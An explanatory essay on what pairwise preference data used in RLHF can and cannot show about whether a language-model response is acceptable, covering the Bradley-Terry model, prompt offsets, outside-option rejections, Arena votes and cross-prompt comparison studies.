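# What Pairwise Preference Data Can and Cannot Show About Whether a Response Is Appropriate

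## What is pairwise preference data, and what does a model learn from it?

Pairwise preference data is a record of choices between two texts written by a language model, a program that continues text. The models behind chatbots take a prompt, which is what a user sends, and return a response. To collect the data, a developer shows a person, called the annotator, a prompt with two responses and asks which is better. The developer then uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these answers to train the model further. This practice is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

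In the project that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters partly on pairwise choices. Annotators preferred its responses to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger that had not had this training. But a model can improve a great deal on data that carries little information about whether a response was acceptable or why the annotator liked it.

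### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. Response A says yes without qualification. Response B explains that ibuprofen can make some of these drugs less effective and suggests asking a pharmacist.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how annotators compared responses for the AI company Anthropic. An annotator chatted with the model, saw two candidate responses at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" meant. In a separate task, annotators tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

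The screen also let annotators mark how strongly they preferred their choice. Bai and colleagues used those marks only to discard the weakest preferences, and recorded every remaining choice as a win of equal weight. The data therefore contain the same entry, B over A, whether an annotator thought response A could put someone in hospital or merely found B better written.

Ouyang and colleagues sped up collection by having annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Their team of about 40 contractors worked through about 33,000 prompts for this stage. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic researchers agreed with their annotators only about 63% of the time.

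Developers then use the choices to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number instead of more text. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses that annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Suppose it initially gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. Under the standard formula, which the next part explains, those scores imply only a 27% chance that an annotator picks B. The annotator did pick B, so the reward model incurs a penalty of about 1.31, which is minus the natural logarithm of 0.27. Training raises B's score and lowers A's. Once B leads by 1, the implied chance of picking B is 73% and the penalty is 0.31. Annotators never supply scores themselves, so training looks for the scores that make their recorded choices most probable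 under the formula.

In the last stage the language model itself changes. It receives fresh prompts (31,000 of them in Ouyang and colleagues' case) and writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable. Annotators play no part in this stage, because the reward model stands in for them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote the quantity that the algorithm maximises as

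R = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the probability that the current language model gives to that response, and π₀ is the probability that it gave before this stage began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its weight. It discourages the model from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to the sort of text on which the reward model learned. With this recipe a 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote summaries of Reddit posts that annotators preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, managed 43%.

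Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, adjusts the language model directly so that, measured against the starting model, the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. It aims at the same penalised objective, because a response's score can be written as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

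### The Bradley-Terry model

The formula that links scores to choices comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and people have long used it to rank sports teams. If response B has score s_B and response A has score s_A, then

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Chess ratings work the same way, and Bai and colleagues equate one unit of reward-model score to about 174 Elo points. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100.

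Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what one has to assume for the formula to describe annotators. Each response to each prompt has a true score, which is fixed and the same for everybody. Each annotator perceives that score with a personal bias added, and picks whichever response comes out higher. The biases vary at random, in such a way that the difference between an annotator's bias towards one response and towards the other follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. Suppose B's true lead over A is 1. An annotator picks A only if a bias towards A outweighs that lead, and under the logistic curve this happens for 27% of annotators. On this reading nobody wavers, and the 73% describes a crowd. (One can also reach the formula by supposing that the randomness lies in each act of choosing.)

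The formula describes annotators' behaviour fairly well, within limits. Bai and colleagues compared their reward models' predictions with choices that the models had not seen. For models trained only on helpfulness data, the predictions closely matched the choices. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning that annotators chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the scores implied. The formula looks less plausible when the gap between scores is very large, because it implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero, whereas tired annotators sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for this by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any response's chance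 of being chosen at 95%.

The assumption of random differences is the weaker one. If 60% of annotators firmly want short answers and 40% firmly want long ones, the formula turns the pooled 60% into a score gap of about 0.4, a mild preference for brevity that none of these annotators has. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, found that a mismatch between the assumed rule and the way annotators really choose can produce badly tuned models, and they suggest that annotators with diverse viewpoints may cause this problem. Annotators can also share errors. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the possible sources of systematic error. Adding annotators does not average out a shared bias, which enters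 the score as though it were quality. Bai and colleagues saw a small example of this when their annotators often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work.

Sun and colleagues argue that the exact shape of the curve hardly matters when a reward model is used to pick the best of several responses, because the model only has to put them in the right order. This seems right for that use, but the penalised objective above depends on the size of a score gap as well as its direction.

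They also contrast reward modelling with Arena, a public site where people compare responses from two unnamed models. Arena had collected 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model, which is enough to estimate each model's score directly. In reward modelling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model can score it only from features of the text that went with winning in other comparisons. It therefore learns a general pattern in the choices rather than a tally of results.

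### Why developers asked for comparisons

To train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between two video clips, each a second or two long. They used comparisons rather than scores mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Someone who scores items from 1 to 10 has to apply the same standard to hundreds of items, and a team of scorers has to share that standard, or one person's 7 will be another's 5. Choosing between two items doesn't require this calibration. The choices were also quick, taking three to five seconds on average.

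They also checked whether comparisons help the learning algorithm, regardless of whether they help people. For this they used each clip's true score, which a computer could supply. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the scores, probably because the scores varied widely in scale. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

Stiennon and colleagues extended the practice to written summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues to general requests. By then there was another reason to use comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues note that they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, since a person can recognise the better of two answers without being able to write either. Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model of the same period, learned from absolute ratings instead. Whether people's comparisons are more reliable than their ratings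 is an empirical question that the convenience of comparisons does not settle.

In the 2017 robot experiments, the two clips generally began from different states, so annotators were judging behaviour in two different situations. They could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they were unable to compare them. Later language-model projects gave both responses the same prompt, and Bai and colleagues left out ties. The Bradley-Terry formula does not require a shared prompt, as Sun and colleagues observe.

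### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons now supply only part of the training signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised edition November 2026) describes three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training on web text. One is imitation of good examples. Another is preference training, which includes RLHF and, in Lambert's account, mostly shapes style and subtle qualities that are hard to quantify. The newest, where most of the innovation now happens, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Developers often combine these methods. For example, the last stage of training for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests.

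The annotator in preference training may also be a language model. A developer can write down principles and have a model use them to choose between responses, which is the approach behind Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Or the developer can give a model a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt, and have it grade responses by those criteria. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Cost is one reason to use AI, since even a small contract for human comparisons runs to about $500,000, and many newcomers do without human comparisons.

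Language models have replaced human annotators in much of this work, but the pairwise question is the same. A model choosing between two responses to a prompt gives the same form of answer as a person, so a limit that comes from the form of the question applies to both. Human choices are still important for testing finished models. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to companies.

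### Appropriateness, and the ways to ask about it

Appropriateness means how well a response fits its prompt and situation, including whether it is acceptable at all. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, annotators rated the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7 and also marked whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. The reward model learned only from rankings, which show how responses compare with each other but not whether any of them is acceptable. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often not a correct answer, only a better one than the alternatives shown.

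Whether a response is appropriate can depend as much on the situation as on the words. Ouyang and colleagues point out that toxic text could do harm in a public chatbot but be useful to someone building a filter for it. Early on, they asked annotators whether a response was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about what customers would do with the output.

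The language-model projects described here relied on within-prompt comparisons for their reward models, but a developer can put the question to an annotator in other forms:

- Within-prompt comparison: which of these two responses to the ibuprofen question is better?
- Cross-prompt comparison: which does better by its own prompt, response B to the ibuprofen question or this limerick for a user who wanted a birthday poem?
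- Single rating: how good is response B on a scale from 1 to 7, with no rival response on the screen?
- Comparison with an outside option: A, B, or neither?
- Stated value for the improvement: how much is it worth, in points or in money, to have B instead of A?

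## Can comparisons show whether a response is good enough?

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a baby, and both of the model's responses recommend a dangerous dose, one a little worse than the other. Another user asks for a birthday limerick and gets two good ones, the first slightly funnier. Let zero be the line between acceptable and unacceptable, and let the true scores be −3 and −4 for the dosing responses and 5 and 4 for the limericks. On each prompt the better response leads by 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model annotators pick it equally often:

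dosing: 1 / (1 + e^−(−3 + 4)) = 73%

limericks: 1 / (1 + e^−(5 − 4)) = 73%

A thousand annotators would split about 730 to 270 on both prompts. A developer who saw only their choices could not tell which prompt had two unacceptable responses.

The same thing happens with any scores. Take a function f(x) that depends on the prompt x but not on the response, and add it to every score. The gap between two responses to the same prompt becomes

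[r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The added term, the prompt offset, cancels. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between the two scores, so the choice probabilities don't change. More comparisons within a prompt improve the estimate of the gap but give no information about the offset. Longer rankings don't help either. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the offset also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of any length.

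A trained reward model outputs a number for each response, but the level of that number comes from the network's starting weights and from patterns that carry over between prompts, and the training penalty doesn't correct it. Some of these patterns may be useful. If rude responses lose on many prompts, the reward model may well give low scores to two rude responses to a new prompt. But this isn't guaranteed, and developers sometimes remove the level on purpose. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier projects shifted the scores to average zero on every prompt. In the example above, the less dangerous dose and the funnier limerick would then both score 0.5.

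### Why the offset often does no harm

Defenders of pairwise data have a good reply, which is that training a language model doesn't require the offset. For the penalised objective described earlier, the best possible model gives response y the probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. An offset multiplies every numerator by e^(f(x)/β), and it multiplies Z(x) by the same amount, so it cancels again. Suppose β is 1 and the starting model gives the two dosing responses 50% each. Their weights are e^−3 and e^−4, or about 0.050 and 0.018, and the trained model gives them 73% and 27%. For the limericks the weights are about 148 and 55, and the result is again 73% and 27%.

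Rafailov and colleagues state the two halves of this argument as lemmas. If two sets of scores differ only by a function of the prompt, they imply the same distribution of preferences (the first lemma) and lead to the same optimal model (the second). A developer who learned the true offsets would therefore aim for the same model, because the model has to give some response to the dosing question and can't choose to receive more requests for limericks instead.

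DPO picks one set of scores from each family of equivalent sets by leaving out the term that depends only on the prompt. This gives the scores a fixed zero, but that zero doesn't mark the point at which a response becomes good enough. A positive DPO score means that training made the response more probable than it was in the starting model, which can be true of a response that recommends the less dangerous of two dangerous doses.

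The second lemma describes the optimum, not the training needed to reach it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that without a correction for the level of the scores, the training updates can vary so much that learning becomes unstable. Standard corrections include subtracting an estimate of the typical score for the prompt.

A refusal can also be one of the responses. If one candidate reads "I can't give you a dose, please call a pharmacist", annotators can compare it with the two dosing responses, and ordinary pairwise data will show that they prefer it to both. This addresses much of the concern for a model that refuses in words, if the developer includes such refusals in the pairs.

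### Decisions that depend on the offset

The lemmas assume that prompts come from a fixed source and that the model must respond to each one. The offset matters when a system compares a score with a fixed threshold or can influence which prompts it receives.

A customer-service system might send its best draft if the score is above zero and otherwise pass the question to a person. Two reward models can fit the comparisons equally well but lead this system to different decisions. One scores the draft with the less dangerous dose at −3, so the system passes the question to a person. The other adds 8 to every score on this prompt, so the same draft gets 5 and the system sends it.

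Filtering by score has the same problem. A developer who keeps only generated responses above some score, perhaps to use them as training examples, may keep or drop all the responses to a prompt because of that prompt's offset. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) derives this for a different kind of system, one that reads a text such as a support ticket and picks an option from a list. Converting scores into probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because four equally bad options get 25% each, as four equally good ones would.

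The offset doesn't affect which response wins in best-of-N, because all N responses answer the same prompt. But the scores can't show whether the winner is good enough to send. If a model has a 2% chance of producing an acceptable response to a hard prompt, 32 attempts will all be unacceptable about 52% of the time (0.98^32), and best-of-N will still return one of them.

Agents raise a different problem, because their actions affect which situations they meet next. Suppose one action leads to a situation where the best response scores −3, and another leads to a situation where the best response scores 5. An agent that maximises its total score takes the second action. Adding an offset of 10 to every score in the first situation raises its best score to 7 and leaves all comparisons within each situation unchanged, but the agent now takes the first action. This also happens to a lesser degree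 in ordinary chat, since a response influences what the user writes next. Annotators can avoid the problem by comparing whole courses of action from the same starting point, because each record then includes the situations that the actions led to, but such records are long and hard to judge.

### The outside option

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose changing the question so that annotators who see a prompt and some responses may choose one response or reject them all. Rejection is the "outside option", an idea from economists' models of choice, in which a shopper can leave without buying anything.

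Each response has a score, as before, and so does rejection. Rho and Lee write the score of rejection as C(x), the standard that a response to prompt x has to meet. As in the Bradley-Terry model, a random error shifts each score, and the annotator picks the option with the highest total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which gives the logistic curve when there are two options, the probability of choosing an option is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each option's score.

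At this point an offset could still hide, since adding the same amount to every score, C(x) included, changes nothing. So they subtract C(x) from every score. Rejection now scores exactly zero on every prompt, and a response's new score, R, measures how far it exceeds the standard or falls short of it:

P(choose response i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + Σ e^(R_j))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(R_j))

The 1 is e^0, the term for rejection, which has a score of zero by convention. The information comes from whether annotators reject both responses when they can. With R scores of −3 and −4, 94% of annotators reject both dosing responses, 5% choose the first and 2% choose the second (the figures are rounded). With scores of 5 and 4, only 0.5% reject both limericks, while 73% choose the first and 27% choose the second. Among annotators who choose a response, the split is 73 to 27 on both prompts, as it was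 before, so only the rejections distinguish the two prompts.

Dividing the first formula by the second and taking logarithms gives

R_i = log [P(choose i) / P(reject all)]

A positive R therefore means that annotators choose the response more often than they reject everything, and a negative R means the reverse. R describes annotators on average, so a response can score above zero even if 40% of them would reject it. The standard also varies with the prompt. Rho and Lee expect it to be stricter for a factual question than for a creative one, so a score of 2 on each does not imply equal quality, and the outside option does not settle how to trade off quality between prompts. Annotators also need to know what happens if they reject everything, because a mediocre response may be better than no answer but worse than a call to a pharmacist.

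The zero also depends on keeping rejections in their natural proportion. If a developer deletes half of them because there seem to be too many, every estimated score rises by log 2, or about 0.69, so a response whose true score is −0.5 appears acceptable at 0.19. Rho and Lee advise against any such rebalancing and suggest treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the language model needs improvement.

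### A test with simulated annotators

Rho and Lee's experiment used simulated choices instead of human annotators. They fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, to write positive film reviews, then had it write two continuations for each of 12,000 prompts taken from negative reviews. An automatic sentiment classifier scored each continuation between −1 and 1, and they counted any continuation with a positive score as acceptable. To simulate each choice, they added random Gumbel noise to the two scores and to a score of zero for the outside option, then recorded the option with the highest total. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices and kept the rest for evaluation.

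Best-of-N became less reliable as N grew. The number of false acceptances, where the winning response scored above zero but was unacceptable, rose from 104 with one response to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the winners improved. The reward model makes errors, so scoring more responses makes it more likely that one of them gets a high score by mistake. This reward model included the outside option, so a zero learned from rejections did not prevent the problem.

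Their remedy is to raise the bar as the number of attempts grows. They first look for hard prompts, generating 150 responses to each candidate prompt and keeping those where fewer than 5% of responses are probably acceptable. From the scores on these prompts they compute F(s), the share of responses that score s or less. For N attempts, the threshold τ is the score at which

F(τ)^N = F(0)

The threshold rises with the number of responses, N, so that the best of N responses to a hard prompt is as likely to fall below it as a single response is to fall below zero. If 97% of responses to hard prompts score below zero, the threshold for 32 responses is the score that only about one response in a thousand exceeds. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.26 for four responses and 0.75 for 32. The system generates 16 responses and stops if the best one exceeds the threshold for 16. Otherwise, it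 generates 16 more and compares the best of all 32 with the threshold for 32. If no response exceeds that threshold, the system can decline to answer or pass the question to a person.

Used as a guardrail, the method cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63. But it also approved fewer of the acceptable winners, 65.7% instead of 95.4%, and the number it wrongly withheld rose from 74 to 548. A second version, the "accelerator", keeps the bar at zero and stops as soon as a batch of 16 contains a response above it. This reduced the average time by about 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but it made 225 false acceptances, so it was no safer than ordinary best-of-N.

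The 70% improvement came from the stricter threshold and the option to withhold, since the baseline and the guardrail used the same kind of reward model, trained with the outside option. The experiment did not include a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons, so it did not measure the benefit of asking annotators a better question. The simulated annotators followed exactly the formula that the reward model assumes, so the results can't show whether people choose that way.

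### Do the options compete independently?

The formula assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The classic counterexample is a commuter who is equally happy to take a car or a red bus. If a blue bus is added that differs only in color, the commuter should still take the car half the time, but the formula gives each option a probability of one third.

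This could distort the zero. Suppose a response is exactly borderline, with half of annotators accepting it and half rejecting it, and we then show a near-copy alongside it. Annotators who rejected the first will reject the second too, so rejection stays at 50% while the two responses get 25% each. The formula then gives each response a score of log(0.25/0.50), or −0.69, so a borderline response looks unacceptable because it was shown with a near-copy. Two samples from the same language model can easily be this similar.

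Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation when all the responses answer one prompt. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this from human votes on Arena, the public comparison site. They found that the results for closely related models did not match what a single score per model predicts. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that picked a winner, while the two models' results against other opponents implied 60.3%.

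Arena shows only two responses at a time, so a direct test gave four language models 138,400 choices among two or three responses. Replacing an unrelated third response with a close relative of the first took votes mostly from the first, as in the bus example. Pooled over prompts, this raised the odds of choosing the second response over the first by about 10%. Within single prompts, which is the case that matters for a reward model, the average shift was only about 3% and could have been zero, although two of the four judges showed a clear effect. The approximation may therefore be tolerable, but the judges were models and could not reject all the responses.

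### What developers do with "neither" and "both are bad"

Some datasets already let annotators reject both responses, but their makers usually discard those answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, gave annotators six degrees of preference and a seventh answer, "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. It excluded those answers from the data, and it deliberately did not offer "equally good", so that annotators would look harder for small differences. Its larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), collected three to five judgements on each pair and applied a stricter rule, removing the whole pair if even one annotator answered that neither response was valid.

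This is reasonable if the aim is a clean ranking, since a preference between two useless responses is mostly noise. But it removes examples that could teach a reward model to tell acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. "Not valid" may also miss some inadequate responses, because an annotator may consider a response valid but not good enough to send.

Arena's voters can choose either response, a tie, or "both are bad". In a public log of 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". The usual rating method treats these two answers the same way. *RSI Arena* (2026), which fits its ratings in the same way as Arena's leaderboard, counts either one as half a win for each model. Two models therefore get the same result from a tie between good responses as from a vote that both are bad.

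*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) separates them by adding an imaginary "bad" model to the Arena ratings, with its score fixed at zero. When both real models have low scores on a prompt, the formula predicts more "both are bad" votes, so a model's score gives information about its absolute quality as well as its rank. This is close to Rho and Lee's idea, and it uses votes from real people.

Ordinary ties are harder to interpret. A chess rating system treats a draw as evidence that two players are about equally strong, and moves their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three sets of Arena votes, 30–40% of which were draws, by comparing four rating systems with and without updates for draws. Ignoring the draws improved predictions of later results, draws included, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms. Leaving out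 the same number of votes at random had almost no effect.

They also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. On an easy factual question, both models are probably right. Bakshi and colleagues found that draws also arise when the responses are alike. Versions of the same model drew 44% of the time, compared with 35% for unrelated models, and pairs with more similar wording drew more often.

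A draw may mean that the question was easy or that the two responses were nearly the same. A developer cannot conclude from either that the models are equally good in general. Tang and colleagues treat all draws as one category, however, so their results mix votes that both responses were fine with votes that both were bad. Separating the two seems the obvious next step, since only votes that both were bad give evidence about a minimum standard.

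### The zero moves

Even when developers keep the rejections, people's standards may change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes between models whose versions stayed fixed from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. If one ignores ties and treats the two responses as equally good, that rise corresponds to a fall of about 0.5 in each response's score under Rho and Lee's formula, even though the models had not changed.

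Each month during 2024, the stronger model in a pair won the same share of the votes that picked a winner, even as absolute judgments drifted. The stability of these relative judgments counts in favour of comparisons.

People seem to have become harder to please as AI improved. The same voters became harsher over time on the same pairs, and those who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder questions do not seem to explain most of this, because the increase in harshness was nearly as large after Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and it also appeared on easy ones. However, they did not have the text of the prompts, so they could not compare verdicts on identical questions. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so it did not reflect the large improvement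 in the models on offer.

Rejections from different years therefore reflect different standards. Pooling them to train a reward model with an outside option makes the model's zero, the threshold for an acceptable response, less precise. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the comparisons as a reference. When they estimated the drift from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average rise for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They also suggest asking annotators both which response in a pair is better and whether each one is acceptable. An annotator who presses "both are bad" can't also say which was worse, and asking both questions would record both judgments. Whether to correct for the drift depends on the purpose, and a company that wants to satisfy today's users should probably use today's standard.

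### Rejections matter more than the fixed zero

With an outside option, annotators supply examples where nothing is good enough, and the formula fixes the score for rejection at zero. Marín tested how much each change contributes in the system that picks an option for a text. All versions used the same underlying network and differed only in the final layer. On 7,537 test cases, a version with the score for "no option fits" fixed at zero made the right decision 69.7% of the time, compared with 69.6% for a version that learned a separate score for "no option fits". A third version, which was trained only on cases with a correct option and relied on a probability threshold, was right 61.3% of the time.

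Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the examples. We would expect this from the algebra above, because subtracting a learned rejection score from every option gives much the same formula as fixing rejection at zero. The fixed zero was slightly better at separating cases with and without a correct option, but the learned score led to fewer confident mistakes. Neither had much effect on which option the system ranked first.

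An earlier prototype gives some reason to prefer the fixed zero in unfamiliar cases. Marín tested it on support tickets whose correct destination was missing from the list, using destinations that had never been missing during training. The version with a learned rejection score did no better than chance at detecting that the destination was missing, while the fixed zero did moderately well. Routing a ticket is simpler than judging a response, because a ticket has a correct destination to check against. But if the result carries over to reward models, the "neither is valid" answers that developers now delete are more valuable than any particular formula for using them.

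## Do people's verdicts change when responses to different prompts are compared?

Ordinary preference data lack the offset between two prompts because annotators never compare responses across prompts. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, had crowdworkers and ChatGPT make such comparisons, and also trained models on the results. They found that a response that had lost on one prompt sometimes beat a response that had won on another, and they concluded that judgements of quality depend on the context of the comparison. Their data do show that within-prompt comparisons leave something out, but similar results would appear if every annotator applied one unchanging standard.

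### How the experiment worked

The researchers reused prompts from two existing datasets. Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation dataset contains Reddit posts with two summaries each, and Bai and colleagues' helpfulness dataset contains everyday questions with two responses each. After removing repeated prompts, the researchers had about 11,800 posts and 12,800 questions.

For the within-prompt comparisons, annotators judged the two responses to each prompt. For the cross-prompt comparisons, the researchers picked one of each prompt's two responses at random, then paired that prompt and response with another prompt and response picked the same way. This produced equal numbers of cross-prompt and within-prompt comparisons without any new text.

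ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 Turbo model of early 2024) judged about 50,000 comparisons for roughly $100. People hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged 2,000, with two people on each. For cross-prompt comparisons, these workers decided whether response A answered its own prompt better than response B answered its own. Their instructions listed helpfulness, natural language and accuracy as things to consider, but left the decision to their preference. ChatGPT's instructions listed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.

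The human work cost $720, or about 18 cents per judgement if two people judged every comparison. At the stated pay of more than $18 an hour, a worker had at most about 36 seconds to read two prompts and two responses, which is not long for a pair of Reddit posts.

A tie in these data may mean that two workers disagreed, or that ChatGPT's answer changed with the order of the responses, even if nobody thought the responses were equally good. Workers could answer that the two responses were equally good or bad, but ChatGPT could not. The researchers asked it every question twice, with the order reversed the second time, and recorded a tie if its answer changed. When they combined two workers' answers, they recorded a tie if the workers preferred different responses. If one worker answered "equal" and the other preferred one response, they recorded that preference.

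### The scratching dog and the chili recipe

In one published example, a user's dog scratches a lot but has no fleas. Response A calls fleas the most likely cause anyway, says there are many others, and recommends a vet. Response B suggests that the dog's skin may be dry and that a bath would help. The annotator preferred A because it gave possible causes and advised seeing a vet.

Another user asks for good chili recipes. Response C offers suggestions, admits it is not an expert, and asks what kind of chili the user wants. Response D says it has no cooking experience, then says it has been programmed to give answers about cooking. The annotator preferred C, which asks a reasonable question, to D, which makes little sense.

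B and D now each have one comparison and one loss, so a developer with only this data cannot tell which is worse. In the cross-prompt comparison, the annotator preferred B because it answered its question and D did not.

All three choices fit one set of scores, for example 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −2 for D. The third choice adds the information that B ranks above D, but it still doesn't show whether B is good enough to send.

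### What the annotators chose

Annotators chose a side in 71% of the cross-prompt comparisons where both responses had won, or both had lost, on their own prompts. Where one response had won and the other had lost, they did not choose the earlier winner in 48% of comparisons. They chose the earlier loser in 19% and tied in 28%. (A table in the 2024 version gives the ties as 29%, which fits the total better.)

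These figures combine people with ChatGPT. The 2024 version also reports them separately:

| Annotators and material | Chose a side when both had won or both had lost | Chose the earlier loser over the earlier winner |
|---|---|---|
| People, Reddit summaries | 73.8% | 22.2% |
| People, helpfulness questions | 77.9% | 21.4% |
| ChatGPT, Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 14.3% |
| ChatGPT, helpfulness questions | 68.5% | 17.6% |
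| Average of the four rows | 71% | 19% |

ChatGPT therefore counts for half of each headline figure. People were more decisive than ChatGPT, and they chose the earlier loser in about 22% of mixed pairs, while ChatGPT did so in about 16%. The human figures are also less precise. If the 2,000 comparisons were split evenly across the two datasets and the two formats, each dataset had about 500 cross-prompt comparisons, and at most about half of those paired a winner with a loser. With 250 such pairs, a figure of 22% has a margin of error of about five points.

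The 71% is weaker evidence than it may seem. If two workers pressed the three buttons at random, they would both press "equal" one time in nine and choose opposite sides two times in nine, so their combined verdicts would still produce a winner in 67% of comparisons. If ChatGPT tossed a coin each time, it would give the same answer in both orders half the time. The actual rates are higher, but a decisive verdict can come from very little judgement.

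Agreement between workers is a better test of whether cross-prompt choices mean anything. The researchers gave a full point when two workers gave the same answer and half a point when only one of them answered "equal", so random answers would score about 56%. For the Reddit summaries, agreement was 69% on within-prompt comparisons but 62% on cross-prompt ones, which is not far above chance. For the helpfulness questions, the scores were 70.1% and 68.8%, so people can apparently compare answers to two everyday questions almost as consistently as two answers to one question.

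The 62% and 68.8% come from a table in the published version, Bansal and colleagues (2025). The text reports cross-prompt agreement as 68%, but the two figures average 65.4%. The 68% was probably carried over from the 2024 version, where the second figure was 74.8% and the average was 68%. The correction matters a little because it widens the gap between within-prompt and cross-prompt agreement from 1.5 points to about four.

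### How often a loser should beat a winner

Bansal and colleagues were surprised that annotators so often passed over the earlier winner, and took this as evidence that people and AI systems perceive a response differently in different contexts. But the earlier winner had only beaten one other response, which may have been very bad, and the earlier loser may have lost to an excellent one. In the earlier example, the losing limerick was far better than the winning paracetamol dose, so an annotator could choose the limerick without changing standards.

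We can work out how often this should happen. Suppose that two prompts have two responses each, that all four scores come independently from the same distribution, and that annotators always choose the response with the higher score. There are 24 possible orders of the four responses, all equally likely. The loser on the first prompt outranks the winner on the second only when both responses to the first prompt outrank both responses to the second. There are two ways to order the top pair and two ways to order the bottom pair, which makes four orders:

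4 / 24 = 1/6, or about 17%

Even with perfect annotators and no difference between the prompts, a response that lost its earlier comparison should beat one that won its earlier comparison in one mixed pair out of six.

The share is higher when some prompts get better responses than others. Let scores follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 among responses to the same prompt, and let the average score of a prompt vary with variance v. Then

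P(loser beats winner) = 1/2 − (2/π) arcsin [1 / (2√(1 + v))]

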